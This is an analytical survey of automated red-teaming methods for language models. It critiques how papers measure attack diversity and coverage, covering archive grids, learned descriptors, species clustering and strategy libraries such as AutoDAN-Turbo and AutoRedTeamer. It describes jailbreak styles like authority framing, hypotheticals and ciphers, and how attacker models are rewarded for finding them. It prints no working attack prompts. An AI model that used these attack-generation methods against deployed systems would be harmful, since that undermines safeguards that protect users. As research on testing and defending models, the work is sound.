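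The measure favours methods that were strong to begin with. On Vicuna 13B, the system of Liu and colleagues scored 55.4% before the defence and 56.3% after it, while a plain reinforcement-learning attacker scored 17.8% and 21.0%. Neither score fell, so a measure based on the change would have put the two methods about level in diversity, despite the large gap between their scores after the defence. That would fit the similarity in meaning of their strategies, which was almost the same for both (0.50 and 0.51).

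Whether a distinction matters also depends on how the developer repairs the model. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. The defence rejected 96.58% of attacks on average when trained on three families of attack (plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and prompts optimised by a program) and 96.44% when trained on the plain requests alone, so distinguishing the three families made little difference to this defence.

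Filters can behave the same way. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. The experiment left each of four attack families out of the training data in turn, and the detector still caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family. Each family came from a different attack tool or paper, so the families may differ more in where they came from than in how the attacks work.

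In *Stable-GFlowNet*, a small Qwen model given ordinary training to refuse Rainbow Teaming's attacks still failed on 83% of the attacks from the paper's new method. A model trained on the new method's attacks failed on only 0.23% of Rainbow Teaming's. The paper attributes the difference to Rainbow Teaming's fixed matrix of styles and topics, which its prompts cannot deviate from.

I would put less weight on the matrix. Every defended model also learned to refuse prompts from two public datasets. Rainbow Teaming's attacks succeeded 66% of the time on the original model but almost never on any defended model, even one trained against a method that found fewer distinct attacks than Rainbow Teaming. Those attacks may simply have been easy to stop. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the closed list, because one attacker was trained and the other only follows instructions.

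### Scoring a method on its own axes

Coverage can also rise because a method's developers count it on the same categories that they trained the method to fill. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, is a clear example. Its 154 cells combine Llama Guard 3's risk categories with Rainbow Teaming's ten styles and an eleventh, the straightforward request, which disguises nothing. The method trains four attackers, each built on the small model GPT-2 and responsible for a share of the styles. A training step works as follows:

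1. Draw a risk category $c$ and a style $s$, and instruct an attacker to write a prompt $x$ that combines them.
2. Send the prompt to the target, which returns a response $y$.
3. Have Llama Guard 3 rate how likely the response is to be unsafe, $r(x,y)$, and how likely it is to belong to the requested risk, $p(c\mid x,y)$. Another language model rates how likely the prompt is to have the requested style, $p(s\mid x)$.
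4. Reward the attacker with the product of the three ratings, averaged over the target's responses:

$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y)\,\big]$$

A prompt rated 0.9 for harm, 0.8 for risk and 0.2 for style scores 0.144, the product of the three, so a harmful response scores low if the attacker missed the requested cell. The prompt then goes into a buffer arranged like a MAP-Elites archive, under the labels the judges rate most likely, and each cell keeps its most harmful prompts for later training. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, the method therefore uses assigned labels to score prompts and measured labels to store them. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it produces most readily.

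The reported 27.63% gain in coverage is relative. It matches the average improvement over GFlowNets, a method that trains an attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. On the three main targets, the new method filled 96%, 98% and 98% of the cells, compared with 74%, 75% and 80% for GFlowNets, so the average gap is 21 percentage points.

The new method earns its reward for reaching those cells. GFlowNets was neither given a risk or style to match nor rewarded for matching one. It promoted variety by keeping its stored prompts apart in wording and embedding distance. The QD-score has the same bias because it sums harm over the same cells.

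An ablation in the paper suggests how much attackers gain just from being told the grid's categories. The developers fine-tuned attackers on example prompts, without reinforcement learning, and either included or left out each example's risk and style in the instruction. Including them raised coverage from 60% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 69% to 83% on Gemma 2 9B and from 73% to 82% on Qwen2.5 7B. The attackers given the risk and style covered at least as many cells as fully trained GFlowNets, although their QD-scores were lower on Llama and Gemma.

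Not all of the gain is circular. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming also search by category, and the same judges gave them coverage of only 40% to 66% and 54% to 82%, respectively. But an archive with one prompt per cell gives the judges few prompts to sort, and relabeling a prompt may leave its cell empty. A trained attacker can keep generating prompts. If 154 prompts fell into the 154 cells at random, they would fill only about 63% of the cells, while 1,000 prompts would fill nearly all of them.

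The developers defend their measure by arguing that embedding distance misses differences in strategy. Two prompts can be far apart in wording and topic and still be the same attack, and it is hard to set a threshold for "too similar". *Active Attacks* supports this argument, since some baselines whose prompts clustered in a few harm categories still scored well on embedding distance. The paper therefore added a categorical distance, which in effect measures how often two prompts fall into different Llama Guard 2 categories.

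This is a good reason not to rely on embeddings alone, but it doesn't justify measuring coverage only on the axes that one method was trained to fill. The developers had a language model that wasn't used in training relabel the styles, and their method still led, with a QD-score of 96.2 on Llama 3.1 8B against 71.7 for GFlowNets. That rules out the quirks of one judge as the reason for the lead, but the second judge used the same 11 styles. The developers acknowledge that another taxonomy could change the scores and leave a systematic study of this to future work.

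Other evaluations have similar problems. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) requires its search to activate a minimum share of six threat categories, then reports the share activated as a result. It also scores novelty as distance from known seeds and public benchmark patterns. This is closer to a test for extension, but it can't distinguish a new kind of attack from unusual wording.

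The bias can also run the other way, toward methods that select prompts by embedding. *Stable-GFlowNet* counts clusters of successful attacks by embedding similarity, and reports 134 clusters for its own method among 1,024 prompts, 33 for Rainbow Teaming and about 18 for ordinary GFlowNets. That method stores a prompt for training only if the prompt's embedding is sufficiently different from those already stored.

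The older methods rank in opposite orders in the two papers. GFlowNets beat Rainbow Teaming on the category grid but lost to it on embedding clusters, so each did better on the measure closer to the other method's own. The difference may come from the set-up, because the papers used different targets and only the cluster count required an attack to succeed. It is still a good reason not to trust a ranking based on a single measure.

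### Fairer comparisons

A fair comparison would give every method the same number of queries to the target and score the same number of finished prompts from each. Raters who don't know which method produced each prompt would then place the prompts on the grid, and a program would cluster them by embedding. The comparison would also score the prompts on a third measure that no method had trained on.

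Robotics has a precedent for scoring one descriptor by another's standard. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) compared a learned descriptor with hand-coded ones in simulated air hockey. It divided the puck's final positions into a grid and measured how varied the paths ending in each square were. A hand-coded descriptor that records only the final position cannot capture that variety.

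The third measure could use another group's list. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* sorts its finished attacks into the 35 tactics of WildTeaming, an earlier project, to check that they vary by more than paraphrase. The entropy over tactics was 2.20 bits for its method and 0.90 for the comparison, equivalent to 4.6 and 1.9 equally common tactics, so both cover a narrow part of the list. Because a borrowed list is fixed, it can show a wider spread over known tactics but can't detect an unknown one. Training the target on one method's attacks and testing it with another's requires no list, provided that the targets learn from equal numbers of attacks and from nothing else.

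No published study appears to have given a grid method and an embedding method equal budgets and scored each on the other's axes and on a third measure. *Active Attacks* comes closest. It reports both embedding and categorical distance, gives its reinforcement-learning methods equal numbers of reward queries, and trains target models on one method's attacks before testing them with another's. But it includes no archive with hand-chosen cells.

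### Removing a category

The most direct way to test whether a search can find styles outside its list is to remove a style and see whether the search finds it again. To test role play, for example, researchers would remove it from the list, along with the mutator's examples of it and any starting prompts that use it. After the search, raters with the full list would label the successful attacks. Researchers would repeat this for each style, because some will be easier to find again than others, and compare the results with those of a search that uses the full list.

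The first result to record is whether the search finds working role-play attacks at all. The second is whether the descriptor gives them their own cell, which the entropies can measure if the removed label replaces the new one. If one can tell from an attack's cell whether it is role play, the search has recovered the distinction. A search with a fixed list can pass the first test, since its mutator may produce role play while writing a hypothetical, but it always fails the second.

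Recovering a style that was removed from the list, such as role play, would not show that the search can discover new ones. The mutator is a language model that was trained on text about role play, so it may only be reproducing what it learned. A failure would be more informative to a developer, because a search that can't recover a well-known style is unlikely to recognise one that nobody has described.

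No one appears to have run this test on an attack archive either. In work on defences, leaving out a family is an established way to test whether a detector generalises, as in the study of leakage attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* has the nearest result for a search. Its library normally starts with attacks that people developed, and a language-model agent proposes more. Against Llama 3.1 70B, its success rate was 0.82 with the full library, 0.75 with only the human attacks and 0.78 with only the agent's proposals.

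So the agent lost little without the human attacks. But the comparison removed all of them at once and measured only how often the replacements worked, so it does not show whether the agent's proposals repeated the human attacks or differed from them.

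## Descriptors learned from data

Designers can train a model to sort the solutions, so they don't have to write a list of categories. Most of the work on these learned descriptors comes from robotics and simulated control, where a program can record everything a robot does. The models learn from recordings of behaviour, from the situations a controller gets into, or from people's judgements of which solutions are alike.

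### Compressing what the search observes

AURORA, the method behind the air-hockey comparison in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, works as follows:

1. Run a candidate and keep the raw record, such as colour pictures from a camera or the full path of an object that the robot pushed.
2. Compress the record into a few numbers with an encoder. These numbers are the descriptor. The encoder can be principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, or an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes the data through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild them.
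3. Store the candidate if its descriptor is far enough from the nearest stored one. Its fitness also counts.
4. At intervals, retrain the encoder on the records of all the stored solutions and recompute their descriptors.

AURORA uses a distance threshold instead of a grid, because nobody knows the shape of the learned space in advance. The algorithm adjusts the threshold during the run, since retraining the encoder changes the distances. If it first trains the encoder at iteration 10, it retrains it at iterations 30, 60, 100 and 150. The gaps grow because the archive changes fastest at the start.

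AURORA did about as well as searches with hand-coded descriptors on three simulated robot tasks. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also found only a very small loss for AURORA compared with MAP-Elites. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025), in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, could not replicate AURORA's original results, although they used the published settings and contacted the developers.

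Their own method, VQ-Elites, puts the grid back. Its encoder $e$ comes with a codebook, a list of $K$ points $c_1,\dots,c_K$ in the compressed space that move during training towards the places where the data lie. Each point is a cell, and a solution $x$ belongs to the nearest one:

$$\text{cell}(x)=\arg\min_i\lVert e(x)-c_i\rVert$$

The search then runs ordinary MAP-Elites. Every five iterations, it retrains the model and re-sorts the whole archive into the new cells.

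Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis tested VQ-Elites on a wheeled robot that had to reach every part of a room, and on a seven-joint robot arm that had to reach one point in as many poses as possible. They measured coverage as the share of cells in a hand-coded grid that held a solution. In an empty room, VQ-Elites and MAP-Elites both covered nearly everything, and MAP-Elites had the better QD-score. In an L-shaped room, VQ-Elites covered far more. A grid designed without knowing where the walls are includes cells that no robot can reach, whereas VQ-Elites places its codebook entries where robots have been. On the arm, coverage was identical when all the joints worked, and VQ-Elites did better when some had limited movement.

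People still made many of the decisions. They chose 2,000 cells and a descriptor of two numbers for the wheeled robot, and 400 cells and five numbers for the arm. Their most important choice was the raw record the encoder learned from. For the wheeled robot, this was a picture of the place where it stopped, which shows little except its final position. The encoder could hardly have learned any other descriptor, and a person writing one by hand would also have picked final position.

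### Embedding the states a controller visits

AutoQD, by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, needs less judgement about what to record. It treats a controller's behaviour as the full set of situations the controller gets into and what it does in them. Control theorists call this the occupancy measure. For a controller $\pi$, it gives every pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ the weight

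$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

where $t$ counts time steps and $\gamma$, here 0.999, makes later steps count slightly less. Under standard assumptions, two controllers with the same occupancy measure are the same controller, so the measure leaves nothing out.

A controller's occupancy measure is too large to use as an axis. AutoQD therefore passes each visited state-action pair through 100 random cosine functions and averages the results over the run, which gives 100 numbers per controller. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two such lists approximates a standard distance between the two occupancy measures, and that the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the number of samples and functions grows. A version of principal component analysis that gives fitter controllers more weight then reduces the 100 numbers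 to four. Dividing each of the four into ten intervals gives a grid of 10,000 cells.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested AutoQD on six simulated tasks, such as walking and swimming, with three runs per method. They compared it with a search that used hand-coded descriptors, two versions of AURORA, and two methods that train a small fixed number of controllers to differ from one another. They sorted every method's controllers into the grid with the hand-coded descriptors and computed the QD-score there. AutoQD had the highest score on all six tasks, which is a strong result because the scoring used the same descriptors as the hand-coded search. On the four-legged Ant, AutoQD scored 3.6 million and the hand-coded search scored 1.8 million.

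The second measure, the Vendi score, is an effective number that needs no yes-or-no decision on whether two items are the same. It starts from a table of how similar every pair is and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the table's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. Ten identical controllers score 1 and ten completely dissimilar ones score 10. AutoQD led on four of the six tasks by this measure, while AURORA led on one and the hand-coded search on the other. The similarities came from a fresh set of random cosine functions, but of the same type that AutoQD uses, so this comparison favours it somewhat.

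Even the fullest description of behaviour has to be reduced to a few axes before a search can sort by it. The designer of an AutoQD search still chooses the number of axes, the width of the cosine functions (which determines how different two states must be to count as different) and the retraining schedule.

### Asking people which two are alike

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, shrink it with the help of human judgement. A person sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A program extracts features from each solution, and a linear projection turns these into a short descriptor $z$. Training adjusts the projection to reduce the loss

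$$\max\big(0,\;m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is distance, $m$ is a margin, and the person has chosen the second solution as the closer one. Suppose the margin is 0.1, and the current projection puts the second solution 0.6 away from the first and the third only 0.5 away. The loss is then 0.2, and training changes the projection until the third is at least 0.1 further away than the second.

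The first judgements are of random solutions, which are mostly poor, so a descriptor learned from them fits later, better solutions badly. Ding and colleagues therefore keep sampling new triplets from the archive, collecting judgements on them, updating the projection with all the judgements so far, and restarting the search from its current solutions.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, a maze robot and text-to-image generation. It beat earlier methods of learning descriptors automatically, and matched hand-crafted descriptors on the arm and the maze. For images, which had no obvious hand-crafted descriptor, it produced more variety than the image model alone, and people in user studies preferred its results. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a parallel method and reports that its descriptors also agreed with human requirements better than descriptors learned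 from data alone.

The judges aren't told in what respect two solutions should be alike, and as Goodman argued, the answer depends on who is judging. Whoever hires the judges therefore chooses the axes indirectly. According to Ding and colleagues, other programs can also supply the judgements, but then whoever selects those programs makes that choice.

A search can use a learned space even when people choose the descriptors. Bendib and colleagues train a model on a large store of recorded robot behaviour so that a vector of 50 numbers specifies a controller, then run MAP-Elites on these vectors instead of on the weights of a neural network. On tasks with rare rewards, their search did well, while the ordinary searches scored close to zero. The designers still supplied the descriptors for the archive, a 50-by-50 grid. Rainbow Teaming similarly uses a pretrained language model to propose prompts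 and a handwritten grid to sort them.

### A descriptor trained on its own finds

When a search learns its descriptor from its own results, the descriptor captures how the solutions found so far vary, but not necessarily the variation that would lead to new ones. Ding and colleagues make this objection to methods without human feedback.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to an attack archive. Suppose an encoder turns each prompt into two numbers. Among the stored prompts, the first number has mean 0 and variance 9, and the second is always 0. A one-axis descriptor from principal component analysis keeps the first number and drops the second. If the mutator then generates a new kind of prompt at (0, 5), its descriptor is 0, like that of many ordinary prompts. It therefore competes with an ordinary elite and is discarded if its fitness is lower.

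The usual remedy is to retrain the descriptor during the search, as all four methods do. If the new kind makes up a share $p$ of the training data in the example, the first number has variance $9(1-p)$ and the second has variance $25p(1-p)$, so the axis switches to the second number only when $p$ exceeds 9/25, or 36%. If the encoder trains only on stored solutions, and fitter ordinary prompts keep replacing the new kind, the share never gets near that level. Keeping a second axis would solve this example, but the problem would return with a third kind of difference.

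AURORA and AutoQD train only on stored solutions. VQ-Elites keeps a record of every candidate it evaluates, including the ones it rejects, which is safer. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis note that a new kind of solution falls outside the model's training data, so its descriptor is unreliable until the model settles. To stop early solutions from blocking later ones, for the first 1,000 of 3,000 iterations they let each new solution take its cell regardless of fitness. In their tests, VQ-Elites did not need this rule, but AURORA performed poorly without it.

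AutoQD had this problem on two tasks despite retraining. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it found many ways of sliding along the ground with small leg movements, all of them slow. On Walker2d, it found variations in how the feet moved but mostly missed gaits that lift the legs. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis think these stable movements were easy to find early and then shaped the four axes. They suspected that giving fitter controllers more weight could make this worse, but removing the weighting on Walker2d made no statistically significant difference over eight runs, so the small number of axes is the likelier cause.

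Retraining also has drawbacks. Each new version of the descriptor moves the stored solutions, and when two land in the same cell, the search discards the weaker one. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis found that updating the model after every iteration, with a single pass over the data, gave worse results because the cells never stopped moving. Updating every 100 iterations with 100 passes worked about as well as their usual schedule, but each update was slow, and the program had to hold all the raw records in memory between updates.

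It is also hard to say how full an archive is when its cells move. To compare methods, Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, like Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, sorted the final solutions into hand-coded grids. Such a grid is available for a robot in a room, but for jailbreaks the equivalent would be the risk and style lists that the learned descriptor was supposed to replace.

### Embedding distance as a reward for attackers

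Red-teamers have used learned similarity mainly as part of a reward, with no archive to sort. In curiosity-driven training, the attacker earns a bonus for prompts unlike the ones it wrote before. In its simplest form, the reward for a prompt $y$ becomes

$$R(y)+\lambda\cdot\text{novelty}(y)$$

where novelty can be the average distance between the embedding of $y$ and those of earlier prompts, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. This is close to Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, with a language model's embedding in place of a position in a maze, and an attacker can collect the bonus by rewording the same trick.

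GFlowNet attackers vary their prompts by sampling them in proportion to reward. If prompt A has a reward of 0.9 and prompt B has 0.85, the attacker writes A 51% of the time and B 49%. These proportions apply to individual prompts rather than kinds of prompt, so if A has nine rewordings that also score 0.9, the ten together take 9.0 of a total of 9.85, and B's share falls to about 9%. Somebody still has to decide that the rewordings are one attack, for instance by setting a minimum embedding distance between the prompts kept for training.

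Later papers use both methods as baselines. In *Active Attacks*, both seemed to produce a narrow range of prompts. GFlowNets did so again in *Stable-GFlowNet*, but they filled most of the category grid in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. Even when the prompts are varied, an embedding reward doesn't sort them into groups that a developer can inspect, so someone has to cluster them afterwards to learn what the attacker has found.

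### Species of prompts without a grid

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, cluster prompts during the search, with no grid or list of styles. Similar prompts form a species, and the search mostly picks parents from within one species or from several different ones, so that one successful family of prompts can't supply all the parents. A species that goes seven generations without improving stops supplying parents.

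They compared two ways of measuring similarity. One uses MiniLM, a small model that turns sentences into vectors. With $\cos(p,q)$ as the cosine of the angle between the vectors of prompts $p$ and $q$, the distance is

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1-\cos(p,q)}{2}$$

The other distance measure uses a model trained to judge entailment, which is whether one text follows logically from another. The distance is 1 minus the average of the model's entailment scores in the two directions, so two prompts are close only if each seems to imply the other.

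They also compared two ways of turning distances into groups. In leader-follower grouping, the fittest prompt in each species is its leader, and a new prompt joins if it is close enough to the leader. In density clustering, a prompt joins if it is close enough to a member that has many close neighbors. These clusters can grow by chaining, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up together even though A and C have little in common. Prompts that fit nowhere stay in an unassigned pool and can still become parents.

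Before the main experiment, Shelar and Desell grouped 3,139 prompts from five earlier runs. The results depended heavily on the threshold for counting prompts as close. The table shows density clustering with MiniLM.

| Threshold | Species | Prompts left unassigned | Largest species' share of assigned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 237 | 48% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 167 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.15 | 83 | 11% | 54% |
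| 0.20 | 20 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

With the same prompts and the same similarity model, the number of kinds of attack can be 167 or one, depending on the threshold used to group the prompts. Shelar and Desell chose a threshold of 0.10, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8.

They then checked whether the prompts in each species shared a topic. They traced each prompt back to its starting prompt, compared it with the starting prompts using another embedding model, MPNet, and reviewed 1,492 doubtful cases by hand. Under density clustering, 1.7% of members were off-topic for their species with MiniLM (39 of 2,358) and 80.6% with the entailment model (1,549 of 1,921). With the entailment model, a single species held 96% of the assigned prompts, and chains of intermediate prompts had linked unrelated topics.

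The grouping method mattered as well as the similarity model. Under leader-follower grouping, which doesn't chain, the off-topic shares were 0.14% for MiniLM and 6.6% for entailment. MPNet is an embedding model like MiniLM, so the check may favour MiniLM's groupings, though hardly by enough to explain a gap of 79 points.

In the main experiment, each setting had ten runs of 2,000 evaluated prompts, each starting from the same 50 prompts from public collections of harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, both wrote the prompts and served as the target. Fitness was the score OpenAI's moderation model gave the response for illicit content, cut by 15% if the response looked like a refusal. The table shows medians over the ten runs, and the last column is the average fitness of a run's 50 best prompts.

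| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Largest species' share of assigned prompts | Fitness of the best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Leader-follower | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| MiniLM | Density | 55 | 21% | 0.80 |
| Entailment | Leader-follower | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Entailment | Density | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | – | 0.60 |

The two density settings reached the same median fitness with very different populations. Among prompts scoring 0.9 to 1.0, the MiniLM setting had 21 species covering 20 topics. The entailment setting had 70 unassigned prompts covering seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from a single starting prompt about attacking databases. These counts seem to pool all ten runs. In a single run, the median number of species whose best prompt scored at least 0.8 was only three for MiniLM and one for entailment, so a developer would get a short list even from the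 better setting.

The fitness figures are uncertain. Density clustering beat leader-follower grouping by 0.050 under MiniLM (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and by 0.156 under entailment (95% interval −0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero, and both compare grouping methods, not similarity models. Shelar and Desell give no interval for the difference between MiniLM and entailment. With this much variation between runs, their equal medians are weak evidence that the two settings search equally well.

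Grouping prompts into species did not preserve variety among the best ones either. Their embeddings grew more alike over time in every setting, with no consistent difference between the ways of grouping. Shelar and Desell warn that the number of species alone is a poor measure of quality or diversity, and recommend reporting fitness, population structure, variety of meaning and topic coverage together. In their results, the setting with the most species did not produce the fittest prompts, and its prompts were not reliably the most varied.

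By the criteria for telling wider coverage from new names, the MiniLM species mostly subdivide the starting topics. One can nearly always infer a prompt's topic from its species, and 167 species seem to have grown from 50 starting prompts, so many topics must contain several species. The entailment species merge topics. Neither setting shows an extension beyond the starting topics. Shelar and Desell label every group by the starting prompts and note that the topics they observed depend on that set. Their manual review included prompts that seemed to have novel topics, but they do not report how many, which would be the most important number here.

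The search is unlikely to produce new topics because each new prompt is a rewrite or blend of existing ones. Shelar and Desell acknowledge that similarity in wording cannot show whether two species exploit different weaknesses. They did not test this by retraining the target on one species and attacking it with another. A first test that needs less compute would be to leave one topic out of the 50 starting prompts and see whether a species about it appears. Ten runs would take little more than a week on one graphics processor, at 18 to 22 hours each.

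## Categories scored or proposed by language models

Shelar and Desell's species have no names, so a developer has to read a species' prompts to learn what they have in common. A language model can put these similarities into words. It can score prompts on an axis that people named, add categories to an existing axis, or propose a new axis.

### Scoring prompts on a named axis

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applied MAP-Elites to creative writing, where the features that readers care about are hard to compute. In one experiment, the search produced short stories about a spy and a politician. One axis ran from romance to horror and the other from a happy ending to a tragic one. The method measures each descriptor by asking a language model which label fits the finished story and converting the probabilities of its answers into a position on the axis.

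The model's labels matched human judgments fairly well. In a blind study, human readers and the model chose the same category for 83% of the sampled texts, and two readers agreed with each other on 80%. The readers were co-authors and colleagues, so the check was not fully independent.

In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five genres by five tones, then judged which genre and tone each finished poem was closest to. When the instruction was only to change an existing poem's genre and tone, some cells stayed empty, such as those for limericks. Naming a target genre and tone in the instruction helped fill them. Like Rainbow Teaming, that version assigns each poem a target cell, but GPT-4 still judges which cell the finished poem belongs in.

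People still have to name the axes. The paper acknowledges that a search over genres will not explore first-person and third-person narration unless someone adds narration as an axis. In a search that varied which of the two characters was the hero, many stories neglected the interaction between them.

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) searched for jailbreaks along two axes they chose themselves. Query indirection runs from 0 for a direct request to 1 for a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. Authority framing runs from 0 for no claim of authority to 1 for an administrator or expert persona. GPT-5-Mini scores each prompt on both axes. With 25 intervals per axis, the grid has 625 cells.

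The search starts from 100 prompts and runs for 15,000 iterations. Fitness is the highest harm score across ten categories, based on two judge models' ratings. The table compares the archive with PAIR, which had the same number of queries.

| Target | Cells filled, MAP-Elites | Cells filled, PAIR | Cells with harm above 0.5, MAP-Elites | Cells with harm above 0.5, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.0% | 61.4% | 370 | 291 |
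| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 63.2% | 146 | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 58.6% | 0 | 0 |

Coverage is the share of cells that hold any prompt, and a harm score of 0.05 seems to be enough to enter an empty cell. GPT-5-Mini therefore had the fullest grid but no harmful cells. PAIR has no archive, yet it filled almost as many cells as MAP-Elites on Llama 3 8B and far more on GPT-OSS-20B. MAP-Elites did better on harmful cells, but it had help that PAIR lacked, since half of its mutations shifted a prompt along one of the two axes.

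The scorer, GPT-5-Mini, may also have shaped the map. Munshi and colleagues found narrow bands of authority framing, near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, where Llama 3 8B's responses were less harmful. They suggest that models recognise authority at discrete thresholds. But language models often give scores in round numbers. If GPT-5-Mini scored in steps of 0.05, the intervals starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76 would be empty, because they contain no multiple of 0.05. Three of these four intervals are next to the reported bands.

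The scorer cannot have rounded every score to a multiple of 0.05, because the archive against GPT-5-Mini filled 452 cells and such scores can reach only 441. Scoring the same prompts with a second model would show whether the bands come from the target or from the scorer.

The two axes add little to Rainbow Teaming's list, which already had hypotheticals and authority manipulation. Munshi and colleagues turned these two styles into scales and crossed them, so a hypothetical that also claims authority gets its own cell. By the criteria for telling wider coverage from new names, this subdivides two old categories and adds their combinations. The grid has no risk axis, so a fraud prompt and a violence prompt with the same two scores compete for the same cell.

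### Adding categories to an existing axis

A list of attack styles can also grow. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a library of strategies from an attacker's trial and error. *AutoRedTeamer* takes attack methods from research papers, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) mines tactics from chatbot users' conversations. These systems keep lists instead of grids, but each entry serves the same purpose as a column in Rainbow Teaming's archive.

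| System | Source of new entries | What admits an entry as new | Treatment of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Liu and colleagues | The attacker model's own attempts | One prompt scores higher than another, and a model names the difference | The naming model sees the existing entries and has instructions not to repeat them |
| *AutoRedTeamer* | Published papers, plus a model's recombinations of them | A high score for novelty, distinctness and reported success, then a working implementation | The distinctness score counts against near-copies before implementation |
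| *WildTeaming at Scale* | Prompts that users wrote | GPT-4 judges that a tactic is not on the existing list | A program merges tactics with similar definitions |

AutoDAN-Turbo starts with an empty library and counts as a strategy any added text that raises the score a model gives to the target's response. It works as follows:

1. Attack 50 harmful requests repeatedly without any strategies, and log each prompt, response and score.
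2. Draw two entries from the log. If one scored higher, have a language model compare the prompts and write a name and short definition for whatever improved.
3. Store the strategy with an embedding of the response that the weaker prompt drew.
4. In later attacks, find the strategies whose stored response resembles the target's latest one, and give the attacker those with the largest gains.

A higher score shows that one prompt worked better than another, but the two may differ in many ways, and the difference the model names may not be the one that caused the gain. The procedure never removes the named feature to check whether the gain disappears.

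The number of strategies depended on the attacker. AutoDAN-Turbo named 21 with Llama 2 7B as the attacker, 56 with Llama 3 70B and 73 with Gemma 7B. Liu and colleagues then let the library of 21 keep growing against seven targets. It stayed at 21 against every target when Llama 2 7B remained the attacker, but grew to between 23 and 35 with six other attackers. Changing the target alone added no strategies, which suggests that the names did not come mainly from weaknesses in the targets.

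Liu and colleagues also added seven human-designed strategies from academic papers, including ciphers and pictures made of text characters. The library grew by 7 to 14 entries, depending on the setting, so it had probably lacked most of the seven. With these additions, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, rose from 88.5% to as much as 93.4%.

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench's requests across eight models from 2024 or earlier, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming with eight fixed styles. The growing list of strategies may not explain the whole difference, because AutoDAN-Turbo also picks strategies to suit the target's latest response. One strategy that Liu and colleagues present as a discovery combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. Rainbow Teaming's list would cover the endorsement under authority manipulation,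 so the strategy combines or subdivides known styles.

AutoRedTeamer takes its new entries from research papers. A language-model agent searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for papers on jailbreaking from the past year, picks promising ones, and writes a program for each attack. Each program must succeed on at least 30% of a validation set, and the agent revises any that fall short.

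The library started with four human-developed attacks and gained eight more. The additions include mutations from Rainbow Teaming, rephrasing a request in the past tense, and two kinds that the developers call novel, based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references. Most of the additions that the paper names were therefore already known to researchers.

The 30% threshold also favours attacks that work often. An unfamiliar attack that succeeds on 5% of requests would need revising, even if it exposed a weakness that no other entry did. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28% of requests, compared with 0% for Rainbow Teaming and 2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. One expert-written prompt from AutoRedTeamer's starting library succeeded on 14% by itself. The system also learns which attacks to combine, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new entries alone.

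*WildTeaming at Scale* introduces WildTeaming, a method that draws its tactics from chatbot users who had not been given a list to follow. The researchers collected single-turn prompts from two public sets of chatbot conversations and kept the roughly 16,850 that a moderation tool had flagged and that succeeded against a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in every prompt, naming and defining any it judged to be new.

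This produced 105,438 labels, which a program grouped into 5,688 clusters by comparing embeddings of their definitions. The team compared definitions because GPT-4 often gave very different names to tactics with the same definition, so counting names would have overstated the variety. The number of clusters depends on the similarity threshold, here 0.75, as it did in Shelar and Desell's experiments.

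The team presents user prompts as the richest source of tactics, but the samples differ in size. A collection of well-known jailbreak templates yielded 510 clusters from 666 prompts, or 0.77 per prompt, compared with 0.34 for the users' prompts. New clusters become rarer as a collection grows, so comparing totals or rates is fair only when the samples are the same size.

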